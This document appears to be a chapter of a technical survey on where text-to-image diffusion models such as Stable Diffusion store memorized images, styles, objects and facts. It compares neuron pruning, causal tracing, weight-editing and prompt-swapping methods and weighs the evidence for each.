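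Researchers measure copying with SSCD, a similarity score from a network trained to detect copied images, and usually count a score above 0.7 as a copy. They distinguish verbatim memorization, where the model reproduces the whole picture, from template memorization, where it reproduces the composition but varies details such as the pattern on a phone case. The question here is whether memorization is local to part of the network, whereas *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses "local" to describe a copied region within the picture. The paper finds such regions from unusually strong attention to the final text token at the last denoising step.

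### Switching off neurons with NeMo

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked in the value layers of cross-attention for the neurons responsible for copying. They define a neuron as one entry of a value layer's output. They searched only the seven value layers in the U-Net's down and mid blocks, because disabling those in the up blocks hardly affected copying.

NeMo starts with a quick test of whether the model is still copying. For a memorized prompt, the first denoising step already pulls different random starts toward the same picture. NeMo runs that one step from ten seeds, subtracts the starting noise from each prediction, and compares the results in pairs using a standard measure of structural similarity. It treats the prompt as memorized if the highest similarity is above 0.428, a threshold set from 50,000 ordinary prompts.

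It then looks for neurons that behave unusually on that prompt. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$, it computes

$$z_i^l(y) = \frac{a_i^l(y) - \mu_i^l}{\sigma_i^l}$$

where $a_i^l(y)$ is the neuron's average absolute activation on prompt $y$, and $\mu_i^l$ and $\sigma_i^l$ are its mean and standard deviation on ordinary prompts. NeMo sets every neuron more than five standard deviations from its mean to zero. If the model is still copying, it lowers the cutoff in steps of 0.25 and also adds the most active neurons in each layer, until the similarity falls below the threshold.

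This first selection includes many neurons that don't cause the copying. NeMo therefore reactivates the neurons, first a layer at a time and then one by one, and keeps only those that restart the copying when reactivated. This reduced the median number of selected neurons from 26.5 to 4 for verbatim prompts and from 674.5 to 21 for template prompts. For 28 verbatim prompts, only one neuron remained.

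Switching off these neurons reduced the median SSCD score of verbatim prompts from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. Image quality on ordinary prompts barely changed, even with 750 neurons off. So the selected neurons are necessary for copying from those verbatim prompts.

These neurons don't necessarily store the picture. Two neurons in the first value layer account for 17 percent of the verbatim prompts, one for several pictures of people and the other for several podcast covers. A neuron shared by several pictures can't contain all the details of each. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe the neurons as triggers for copying that other parts of the U-Net carry out. The trigger is easy to disturb without locating any neurons. In their comparison, adding four random tokens to the prompt also lowered the score to 0.09.

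### A few heads in the early layers

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, made a similar claim about whole heads. Their score compares each head's attention in the two passes of classifier-free guidance:

$$S_{l,h} = 1 - \cos\!\left(A^c_{l,h},\, A^u_{l,h}\right)$$

Here $A^c_{l,h}$ and $A^u_{l,h}$ are the attention maps of head $h$ in layer $l$ with and without the prompt, each flattened into a vector. A high score means the prompt greatly changes where the head attends. A few heads in the early layers scored far above the rest with memorized prompts, while scores were more even with ordinary prompts. This fits the finding in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* that, with memorized prompts, attention is excessively concentrated on a few trigger tokens. The pass without the prompt contains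 no such tokens, so a head that focuses on one will have very different maps in the two passes.

Lian and colleagues then scaled down three heads in each of the first four layers. Scaling down the highest-scoring heads greatly reduced copying, scaling down the lowest-scoring ones did almost nothing, and scaling down random heads had a moderate effect. Their final method takes the difference between a head's outputs in the two passes and subtracts only the part of the output that lies along that difference, which changes the head's output less than removing the head would.

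They applied this method to different groups of Stable Diffusion v1.4's 16 layers, which they number from 0:

| Layers treated | SSCD (lower means less copying) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.301 |
| 0–3 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| 4–7 | 0.426 | 0.269 |
| 8–11 | 0.441 | 0.293 |
| 12–15 | 0.396 | 0.297 |
| 4–15 | 0.218 | 0.193 |

The first four layers matter most. Treating the other twelve together also more than halved the copying, but it reduced prompt matching much more than treating the first four did. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the early layers again had the largest effect, though treating layers 4 to 7 also lowered SSCD substantially, from 0.631 to 0.398.

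Lian and colleagues also compared their selected heads with NeMo's neurons. Each neuron in a value layer belongs to one head, and 61.40 percent of NeMo's neurons fell inside the selected heads overall, compared with 77.14 percent in layers 0 to 3.

The paper doesn't give a chance level for these figures. By default, the method selects three of the eight heads in a layer for this model. Three random heads would contain 37.5 percent of a layer's neurons on average, so the overlap in layers 0 to 3 is about twice the chance level. For the overall figure, chance is also 37.5 percent if the team selected heads in every layer. If they selected heads only in layers 0 to 3, as in their main experiments, neurons in later layers could never count toward the overlap. The two coverage figures would then imply that roughly 80 percent of NeMo's neurons lie in the first four layers, so chance would be about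 30 percent.

The overlap is thus well above chance, and the two methods don't guarantee it, since one uses value activations and the other attention weights. Still, a few neurons recur across many prompts, and the same heads may too. A stricter test would compare each prompt's neurons with the heads selected for a different memorized prompt.

### The case against locality

The sharpest challenge to NeMo is *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes all five NeMo researchers. It examines whether pruning removes a picture from the model or only stops the original caption from producing it.

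They left the pruned network unchanged and searched for a new input. Starting from the caption's text vectors, they repeatedly adjusted them so that the network became better at removing noise from the memorized picture. The resulting vectors don't have to correspond to any sentence. After 50 adjustments, they generated ten images and counted the picture as retained if at least one scored above 0.7 on SSCD. They repeated the test on a network pruned with Wanda, which prunes 1 percent of the weights in certain fully connected layers. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the model could still reproduce.

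| Model and pictures | Original caption | Optimized text vectors |
|---|---|---|
| After NeMo, memorized pictures | 20 | 99 |
| After Wanda, memorized pictures | 0 | 72 |
| Unpruned, non-memorized pictures | 0 | 0–2 |

With NeMo, a single adjustment brought back 73 percent of the pictures. Repeating NeMo didn't help. Kowalczuk and colleagues found new text vectors, pruned the neurons those vectors activated, and searched again. After five rounds, new vectors still recovered 99 percent of the pictures.

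The optimized vectors could contain the picture themselves, since they consist of 59,136 numbers and the latent image has only 16,384. With 1,000 adjustments, Kowalczuk and colleagues could make the model produce any of 100 pictures it had not memorized. But those pictures needed about 500 adjustments, while memorized ones typically needed about ten. The limit of 50 adjustments is a practical cutoff, but this difference is good evidence that the pruned network still contained the memorized pictures.

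They offer three further arguments that memorization is spread out:

- **Inputs:** They started from 100 random points in the space of text vectors, and every search reached the same memorized picture. The final vectors were even farther apart than the starting points.
- **Activations:** These 100 inputs produced activations about as different from one another as the captions of 100 different memorized pictures did.
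- **Weights:** NeMo and Wanda selected different weights depending on which input they analyzed. For Wanda, the overlap between two inputs for the same picture was below 0.6 in most layers.

The argument from activations is weaker than it looks for the layers NeMo uses, because a value layer computes its output directly from the text vectors. Very different vectors will almost inevitably produce different activations there. Kowalczuk and colleagues did find similar variation throughout the U-Net, but they measured it at the first denoising step, before the picture had taken shape, so the inputs could still converge on a shared mechanism later. They also acknowledge that memorization might be local in parts they did not examine closely, such as the self-attention or convolutional layers.

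The experiments show that NeMo's neurons are one of many routes by which the model can reproduce the picture. Switching them off stops the caption from producing it but leaves the other routes intact. This is compatible with the original experiment, in which the neurons were necessary for copying from a given prompt, but it rules out the stronger claim that the neurons contain the picture.

Removing the picture itself took broader changes. Wanda succeeded when it pruned 10 percent of the weights instead of 1 percent, but image quality dropped sharply and the model became worse at drawing ordinary things that appeared in the memorized pictures, such as a woman. At least some of those weights are therefore also used for general concepts. Retraining all the weights against a changing set of optimized inputs worked better, leaving only 2 percent of the pictures recoverable with no loss of image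 quality. This doesn't prove that every weight was involved, since changing all of them would also work if the picture were stored in some unknown part of the network.

No one has yet run this test on the heads found by Lian and colleagues. The team evaluated its method on known memorized captions and did not search for other inputs that might reproduce the images. The method may be more robust than NeMo's pruning because it selects heads for each input instead of disabling a fixed set of neurons. But if optimized text vectors can produce the same images through other heads, then memorization isn't localized in those few heads, just as it wasn't in NeMo's neurons.

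## Restoring one layer at a time in Stable Diffusion

NeMo and the attention-head experiments weakened parts of a working network and measured what disappeared from the image. In causal tracing, researchers instead corrupt the prompt, restore a single layer's original activations, and check whether the missing concept returns. If it does, those activations are sufficient to restore the concept, though they may not be necessary for it.

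Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed the procedure in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where language models store facts. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and ran each prompt three times. In the first run, they saved the model's activations. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model tended to stop predicting "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored the activation at one token and one layer to its saved value. If "Seattle" became likely again, that activation carried information about the fact.

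Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of MLPs (small fully connected networks that process each token separately) recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

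### From a probability to a picture

Basu and colleagues adapted the three runs to Stable Diffusion v1.4. For the caption "airplane in the style of van gogh", the procedure is:

1. **Clean run:** Generate the picture normally.
2. **Corrupted run:** Add Gaussian noise to the word embedding of "van gogh", the vectors that represent those words. The picture loses the style.
3. **Restored run:** Keep the noisy embedding, but overwrite one layer's activations with those from the clean model at every denoising step.

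A language model predicts the next word in one pass, while Stable Diffusion runs its U-Net dozens of times per picture. Restoring the layer at only one of these steps would leave the noisy prompt controlling all the others.

Pictures also have no single right answer whose probability could be measured. Basu and colleagues use the CLIP score between the picture and the original caption $c$ instead. The indirect effect of layer $a$ is how far restoring it moves that score:

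$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = \left|\,\mathrm{CLIP}(x^{\text{restored}}_a, c) - \mathrm{CLIP}(x^{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\right|$$

Suppose the clean picture scores 0.30 and the corrupted one 0.20, so the noise lowers the score by 0.10. If restoring layer A raises the score to 0.28, the indirect effect is 0.08, or 80 percent of the loss. If restoring layer B raises it only to 0.22, the indirect effect is 0.02, or 20 percent.

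Basu and colleagues then drop the corrupted term and use the restored score alone. They can do this because the corrupted picture is the same whichever layer they restore, so subtracting its score shifts every layer's score by the same amount. Layer A scores 0.06 higher than layer B on either measure. The two measures can rank layers differently only when restoring a layer makes the picture worse. For example, a layer with a restored score of 0.15 would have an indirect effect of 0.05, more than layer B's, because the formula ignores the sign. The restored score alone more sensibly ranks that layer last.

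However, the shortcut can't be used to compare captions. If the corrupted picture for another caption already scored 0.26, a restored score of 0.28 would be only a small improvement.

### Captions and cutoffs

The experiment covered 70 U-Net layers: 26 in the down blocks, 5 in the mid block and 39 in the up blocks. The captions followed fixed templates:

| Attribute | How the captions were built | Number |
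|---|---|---|
| Objects | 24 objects in 7 places | 168 |
| Style | 80 objects in 7 artistic styles | 560 |
| Color | 80 objects in 7 colors | 560 |
| Action | 14 animals doing 4 things | 56 |

Basu and colleagues also wrote captions for viewpoint and object count, but Stable Diffusion often got these wrong even in the clean run. They left both out of the main analysis because tracing requires a correct picture to restore.

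To decide which layers count as causal, they asked people to judge restored pictures for ten prompts per attribute. They kept the layers that worked for all ten prompts and calculated each one's average CLIP score. They then used the lowest of these averages as the cutoff for that attribute across the full set of captions. The cutoff is therefore based on human judgment, but a single borderline layer, judged on only ten prompts, determines it for all 70 layers.

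### Causal layers throughout the U-Net

Causal layers were spread throughout the U-Net, most densely in the up blocks, and differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colors or actions. A residual layer in the second down block restored objects, and a feed-forward layer (the U-Net's version of an MLP) in the same block restored colors. The cross-attention layer in the mid block restored actions.

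That last result is an exception to one of the paper's main conclusions, that cross-attention layers are not causally important and much of the knowledge is stored in residual and self-attention layers. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the architecture, because a prompt can enter this U-Net only through cross-attention. The U-Net has 16 cross-attention layers, and restoring one leaves the other 15 still receiving the noisy text. The layers could therefore matter a great deal together even if hardly any of them can restore a concept alone.

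The first self-attention layer evidently carries information about style, but the style result doesn't show that its weights store what Van Gogh's style looks like. In each denoising step, this layer runs before any cross-attention layer, so it has not yet received anything from the prompt in that step. Its activations in the clean and corrupted runs can differ only because the half-finished pictures differ. The clean picture begins to look like a Van Gogh during denoising, so copying the layer's activations at every step feeds information from that picture into the corrupted run.

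The same caution applies to later layers, whose activations also depend on all the layers before them. Near the end of the network, these activations contain much of the information needed to predict the noise. This may be why so many causal layers are in the up blocks.

A further test by Basu and colleagues fits this explanation. They replaced the embedding of the entire caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. In their example pictures, restoring a residual layer in the second down block still brought back the right object. The restored activations must therefore hold enough information to produce the object without further input from the prompt. Basu and colleagues describe such activations as signatures of visual attributes.

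### A single state in the text encoder

The results for the text encoder were much simpler. Its 12 blocks each have a self-attention layer and an MLP, giving 24 layers to test. Only the output of the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token, such as "gogh" in "van gogh", restored the pictures. This was true for all four attributes. Example pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder, showed the same pattern.

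The contrast with GPT's middle MLPs may have more to do with when tokens exchange information than with where the encoder stores concepts. Restoring the subject's clean vector in the first block lets later tokens read it in the remaining 11 blocks. If the vector is restored in the sixth block, the end token, which strongly influences the image, has already taken in noise several times. Meng and colleagues proposed that GPT copies facts from the subject to the last token only in its higher layers, so a repair could work in more of the earlier layers.

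If this explanation is right, the first self-attention layer stands out because it is closest to the damage. The fact that restoring it works would not show that the layer stores knowledge of objects, styles and colors.

### Editing the causal layer with Diff-QuickFix

Basu and colleagues tested the text-encoder result by changing the layer's weights. Their method, Diff-QuickFix, makes the layer map one concept to another. For example, they removed the Eiffel Tower by mapping it to the Taj Mahal.

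The method changes only $W$, the matrix that produces the final output of the self-attention layer. For each pair of captions, $k_i$ is the vector that enters this matrix at the last subject token of the old caption, and $v_i$ is the matrix's original output for the replacement caption. The new matrix should turn each $k_i$ into $v_i$ while staying close to the original matrix $W'$:

$$\min_W \sum_i \lVert Wk_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W'\rVert^2$$

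The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method resists changing the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly, without any training:

$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^T\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

With only one pair, the edited layer's output for the old concept is

$$Wk = \frac{\lVert k\rVert^2\, v + \lambda W'k}{\lVert k\rVert^2 + \lambda}$$

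This is a weighted average of the target and the old output. If $\lVert k\rVert^2 = 9$ and $\lambda = 1$, the output moves 90 percent of the way to the target. An input at right angles to $k$ gives the same output as before, which helps explain how an edit can leave other concepts unchanged. When Basu and colleagues removed one concept at a time, CLIP scores for the other concepts they tested hardly changed.

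The edit takes less than a second. After Basu and colleagues changed the model's president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the CLIP score for the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. In another test, they removed the styles of 50 artists at once, and the average match between the pictures and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21.

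Basu and colleagues removed or updated concepts by editing the first self-attention layer, which they number 0. Applying the same method to self-attention layers 1 to 11 left the pictures largely unchanged. They take this as evidence that finding the causal layer matters for editing.

The edit doesn't remove the concept from the whole model. The prompt "Starry night painting", which doesn't name the artist, could still produce Van Gogh's style, and prompts about Parisian scenery still produced the Eiffel Tower. Basu and colleagues note that the edit leaves the U-Net unchanged and that an optimized prompt might recover the concept, much as optimized text vectors recovered memorized pictures after NeMo's pruning.

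### Whether an edit confirms a location

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption that an edit works best where the model stores the knowledge, using 652 facts known to the language model GPT-J. They traced each fact, then used ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, to replace it by changing one MLP layer. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers.

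The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 percent. One reason is that the average success score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. When an edit works at almost every layer, its success at one of them is also weak evidence that the fact was located there.

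Hase and colleagues tried to make the two tests more alike. In one version, they trained the model to give the correct answer even when the subject was noisy, which closely matches tracing. The tracing results then explained about 3 percent more of the variation, still very little. The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have built up. On this view, the layers where tracing finds information need not be the layers where researchers can intervene successfully.

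Diff-QuickFix worked at only one of the text encoder's 12 layers, but *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) successfully edited much later layers of the same encoder, so the Diff-QuickFix result is not a clear counterexample. *ReFACT* changed an MLP in layer 9 for one set of edits, such as making roses blue by default, and an MLP in layer 7 for edits to people's roles and the appearance of things. On the prompts used for the edits, about 98 percent of the pictures in the first set and 93 percent in the second matched the new target.

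Diff-QuickFix uses the layer's normal output for the replacement caption as the new output. ReFACT instead searches for an output that makes the encoder's end token resemble the end token of the target caption, so it can compensate for what the other layers do. ReFACT's results show that a successful edit need not take place at the single state that tracing found. But because ReFACT edits MLPs rather than self-attention layers, its results don't prove that self-attention layers 1 to 11 can be edited.

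The best layers to edit can depend on the kind of edit. When Arad and colleagues changed facial expressions, editing the encoder's lower layers worked better than editing the higher ones, the reverse of what they found for most other edits.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example of how a weak editing method can make a location look special. They chose the 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads had much less effect. This looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

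But when Wang and Veitch optimized the edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well. They then tested 24 random heads one at a time and found five where an edit matched the result of tuning all layers. The original contrast had come largely from the editing method. The same may be true of the contrast between layer 0 and layers 1 to 11 in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. A fairer test would compare the best possible edit for each layer.

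### What the restoration test can miss

Restoring one layer at a time can miss layers that work only in combination, as the 16 cross-attention layers may do. For this reason, studies of language models often restore several neighboring layers together. Hase and colleagues used groups of five by default, and *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated its single-layer test with groups of three in case neighboring layers shared the information. Grouping can affect the results, though. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that restoring groups produced sharper peaks than adding up the effects of individual layers. Groups of neighbors would also miss the combined effects of distant cross-attention layers. The later method of component attribution estimates the effects of many components together.

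The noise is another source of uncertainty. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to swapping the subject for a similar one, such as replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also found the pattern less stable than Meng and colleagues had reported.

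Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes activations outside their normal range and disrupts the mechanisms that researchers are trying to trace. In a test on sentences about two people, noise made one attention head seem harmful, although earlier work had shown that the head helps. The evidence for this explanation is tentative, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave sharper peaks than noise. The amount of noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can recover the right answer even if no activations are restored.

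In Stable Diffusion, replacing "van gogh" with "monet" would keep the corrupted prompt natural, but, as with the red and blue dresses, the test would miss layers that handle painting styles in general.

Even a perfect repair experiment would need a good score. CLIP compares the picture with the whole caption, so for "airplane in the style of van gogh", a more recognizable airplane could raise the score even if none of the style was restored. Comparing the picture with "van gogh" alone would reduce this problem. The human ratings help set a sensible cutoff, but when Basu and colleagues apply that cutoff to hundreds of captions, the decision again depends on the CLIP score.

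### The retest on SDXL and DeepFloyd

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) repeated causal tracing on the text-to-image models SDXL and DeepFloyd. Tracing failed to pinpoint localized knowledge in either model, so it found no counterpart to the single causal state in Stable Diffusion's text encoder.

Differences between the text encoders may explain part of this. SDXL uses two CLIP-type encoders side by side, so repairing a layer in one can leave the other's output corrupted. DeepFloyd uses an encoder from the T5 language model, in which tokens can attend to words on either side. Noise in the subject can therefore spread to the whole prompt in the first layer, and repairing one token after that may be too late.

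The negative result means that the pattern found in early versions of Stable Diffusion is not a general property of text-to-image models. The tested models might still have localized knowledge, held in small groups of layers that restoring a single layer can't detect. The same paper therefore introduced LocoGen, which gives a few neighboring cross-attention layers a different prompt instead of restoring one layer in a noisy run.

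## Giving a few cross-attention layers a different prompt

LocoGen relies on the fact that a U-Net's cross-attention layers can receive different prompts. *P+* (Voynov, Chu and colleagues, 2023) had already divided Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers into coarse ones, which work on small grids, and fine ones, which work on large grids. When the coarse layers received "green lizard" and the fine layers received "red cube", the model drew a red lizard. With the prompts swapped, it drew a green cube.

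To measure the effects of this prompt swap, they used 64 pairs of prompts such as "green bicycle, oil painting" and "red house, vector art". They switched the 16 layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from the first prompt to the second in stages, starting with the coarsest. The object changed as soon as the coarse layers received the second prompt. The color changed only near the end, and the style changed gradually. The fine layers always switched last, so this experiment can't show whether color needs all the layers or only the fine ones. The red lizard suggests that the fine ones are often enough.

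### How LocoGen searches

LocoGen, from *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, looks for the smallest group of neighboring layers that controls an attribute. To find where the style of Van Gogh enters the network, it works as follows:

1. Take a prompt with the attribute, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and one without it, such as "a painting".
2. Give the second prompt to $m$ adjacent cross-attention layers and the first prompt to all the others, then generate a picture.
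3. Compute the CLIP score between the picture and the first prompt, and average it over many prompts.
4. Move the window along by one layer and repeat. The window with the lowest average is the answer.

For facts, such as who the British monarch is, LocoGen uses a slightly different score. The second prompt names the new answer, and LocoGen picks the window of layers that produces the images that best match that answer.

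In the chosen layers, the keys and values come from the second prompt, while the queries still come from the image. The swap affects only the guidance pass that uses a prompt, so guidance amplifies the swap's effect.

LocoGen sets $m$ by widening the window until the attribute is mostly gone. For style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score stopped falling after $m = 2$. For the other models, the search was limited to values near the same fraction of the layers.

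Looking only at adjacent layers makes the search affordable. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, so with $m = 5$ there are $70 - 5 + 1 = 66$ windows. The number of ways to choose any five layers is

$$\binom{70}{5} = 12{,}103{,}014$$

At ten seconds per picture and one prompt, the 66 windows take 11 minutes. All the possible sets would take almost four years.

Using only adjacent layers can miss layers that work together but are far apart. Layers are adjacent if they run one after another, and a U-Net works on fine grids at both its beginning and its end. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, four of the ten fine layers run before the six coarse layers and six run after. A narrow window can't cover both groups of fine layers, which could be a serious problem for color. LocoGen's experiments covered only style, objects and facts, so they didn't test this.

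A swap can also miss a layer if a distant layer can do the same job. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that methods that corrupt parts of a working language model can't fully recover such redundant components either. A swap can also find only attributes that the prompts name. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) studies the choices a model makes when the prompt leaves an attribute open.

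### Where the attributes turned up

The table gives the first layer of each window. OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from the image generator Midjourney.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 (m = 2) | 6 (m = 2) | 6 (m = 2) |
| OpenJourney | 8 (m = 2) | 6 (m = 2) | 6 (m = 2) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 (m = 2 or 3) | 8 (m = 3) | 7 (m = 3) |
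| SDXL | 45 (m = 3) | 15 (m = 5) | 45 (m = 3 or 5) |

Two cells have two values because the paper is inconsistent. For facts in SDXL, the main text gives $m = 3$, but a figure caption and an appendix that lists one value per model both give $m = 5$. The starting layer is 45 in both cases, so only the number of layers needed differs.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, all of these windows lie at the two coarsest resolutions. This agrees with Voynov and colleagues' result for objects. For style, the range is narrower than theirs, perhaps because LocoGen only has to weaken a style, while their experiment had to replace it with another. In SDXL, layer 15 is in the down blocks and layer 45 in the up blocks, two regions where researchers later trained sparse autoencoders.

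Swapping the prompt in a window of layers often weakens a style without removing it. Five raters compared 132 pairs of pictures, made with and without the swap, and scored the change from 1 (attribute still there) to 5 (completely changed). The paper's reported success rate of 92.58 percent counts every rating above 1. Ratings were at least 4 in 87 percent of cases for facts, 62 percent for objects and 38 percent for style.

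In DeepFloyd, an attribute had no fixed location. With $m = 3$, the window for the president of the United States started at layer 12 and the one for the British monarch at layer 6. The window for Van Gogh's style started at layer 12 and the one for Monet's at layer 16. LocoGen averages over prompts before it picks a window, which can hide such differences, so the results for the other models also call for caution.

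"Objects" may also be too broad a category. *Abstract-LoRA* (Hu, 2026) swapped prompts in whole blocks of SDXL, starting from "A woman taking a selfie in a plain background". Replacing "woman" with "man" in one block changed the person but not the background, and replacing "plain" with "complex" in another did the reverse. Hu was refining B-LoRA, a method that assigns an image's content and style to different blocks and trains small additions to their weights. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) also found B-LoRA's division too coarse.

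### Changing the word on a sign

Text drawn inside a picture, such as the word on a sign, is a good test because software can read it. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues, 2025) changed one attention layer at a time and checked whether a new word appeared. In SDXL, only layers 55, 56 and 57 of the 70 responded strongly. In DeepFloyd, only layer 17 of 22 did, and in Stable Diffusion 3, only layer 10 of 24.

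Stable Diffusion 3 needed a different kind of swap because it uses joint attention. Its text vectors change from block to block, so the tenth layer, for example, doesn't normally receive the text encoder's output directly. Staniszewski and colleagues therefore ran the model on the new prompt first and saved the text tokens' keys and values at every layer. They then generated the picture from the original prompt, replacing the text keys and values in one layer with the saved ones.

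The next table shows how well the word in the picture matched the original word and the new one, before and after the selected layers received a different prompt. The score runs from 0 to 1 and counts matching letters, so the new word scores above 0.2 even before the change.

| Model | Original word, before | Original word, after | New word, before | New word, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.354 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.324 |
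| DeepFloyd | 0.554 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 0.475 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.544 | 0.266 | 0.231 | 0.333 |

In SDXL and DeepFloyd, the new word's score after the swap is close to the original word's score before it. In Stable Diffusion 3 it isn't, so that model's layer is better at removing the old word than at producing the new one.

The selected layers respond to very little else in the prompt. When the new prompt also described a different scene, the word changed but the scene stayed close to the original description.

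Staniszewski and colleagues also compared the partial swap with using the new prompt in every layer, replacing an offensive word with a harmless one in 400 prompts. In SDXL, the match with the offensive word was 0.20 after changing three layers and 0.19 after changing all 70. But the three-layer swap altered the rest of the picture much less, with a structural similarity to the original of 0.79 instead of 0.66. For this narrow task, the word that appears in the image evidently depends nearly entirely on those three layers.

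### Editing the layers that LocoGen finds

The LocoGen team also turned the swap into a permanent edit, called LocoEdit. It changes the key and value matrices in the selected layers, so that the name of a concept has the effect of a neutral phrase. Let $x_i$ be the text vector of the concept's last token in the original prompt, $x'_i$ the corresponding vector in the neutral prompt, and $\hat W$ the original key matrix. The new matrix $W$ is the solution of

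$$\min_W \sum_i \lVert x_i W - x'_i \hat W \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - \hat W \rVert^2$$

and LocoEdit does the same for the value matrix. The calculation has the same form as the one in Diff-QuickFix, but it applies to the U-Net instead of the text encoder.

LocoEdit removed styles, changed trademarked characters and updated facts in all four models in the table of locations, though it weakened styles less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. It had little effect on unrelated pictures. On 320 ordinary prompts, the average CLIP score (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 30.04 before editing, 29.99 after a style edit and 29.40 after an object edit. Editing every cross-attention layer instead of a few gave wrong pictures for some objects and facts.

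The edit's success adds less support for the locations than it seems to. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the edited layer should produce almost the same key and value for "Gogh" as the original layer would for the neutral phrase. This amounts to swapping the prompt for that one token, so if the prompt swap removes the style, we should expect the edit to remove it too.

The edit failed on DeepFloyd, although the prompt swap had worked there. The team thinks it failed because DeepFloyd's T5 text encoder also puts some of the style in the tokens after "Gogh", and LocoEdit changes the response to only one token.

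For style, the team narrowed the location further, to individual neurons in the key and value outputs of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to prompts with and without an artist's name. Switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons in the selected layers removed much of the style. Switching off more neurons removed more of the style but also made the pictures worse, probably because the neurons serve other purposes too. As with NeMo's neurons, this doesn't show that the style is gone from the network.

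### Why the two causal tests disagree

In the restoration experiments, Basu and colleagues concluded that cross-attention layers were mostly unimportant. LocoGen, which Basu also co-wrote, finds that two of these layers can control a style. Both results can be true, because restoration tests whether one layer can restore a concept, while swapping the prompt tests whether the concept still appears in the image when a few layers receive a prompt that omits it.

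An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a picture looks like a Van Gogh if the cross-attention layers supply at least 7 units of style. Two neighboring layers supply 4 units each, and the other 14 supply 3 in total:

| Experiment | Units of style | Van Gogh style? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal picture | 11 | yes |
| Neutral prompt in one of the two layers | 7 | yes |
| Neutral prompt in both layers | 3 | no |
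| Noisy prompt, one of the two layers restored | 4 | no |
| Noisy prompt, both layers restored | 8 | yes |

LocoGen would find these two layers at $m = 2$. Restoring one layer at a time would miss them, and Basu and colleagues didn't restore layers in pairs. The same limitation could explain why restoration found hardly any causal layers in SDXL's U-Net (about 5 percent) and no strong ones in DeepFloyd's, even though swapping prompts changed the pictures in both.

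Other differences between the experiments could add to the gap. The remaining cross-attention layers receive noisy text in a restoration run, which may push the picture toward something else, but they still receive the original prompt in a swap. Basu and colleagues also set a strict cutoff, while LocoGen reports whichever window does best.

Swapping the prompt can't test residual or self-attention layers, because they have no text input to replace. If giving two cross-attention layers a different prompt removes Van Gogh's style, the style enters the U-Net largely through those two layers. The weights that turn this signal into brushstrokes could be elsewhere, for instance in the residual layers that can restore a concept by themselves. The LocoGen result is therefore compatible with those residual layers being important.

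The experiments with signs show that a single cross-attention layer can sometimes introduce a concept as well as remove one. This is easier than restoring a whole object, because all the other layers still receive a prompt for a sign with a word on it, and the one layer only has to supply a different word.

### Is the effect direct?

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* says that LocoGen measures a layer's direct effect on the picture, while restoration measures its indirect effect. The terms come from causal inference. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) explains that researchers can measure one event's direct effect on another by holding constant everything that lies between them.

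Restoration fits its label well. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), a later information theory paper with the same main title, describes the natural indirect effect as the change in an outcome when the input stays the same but an intermediate variable takes the value it would have under a different input. Restoration does this with a layer's activations.

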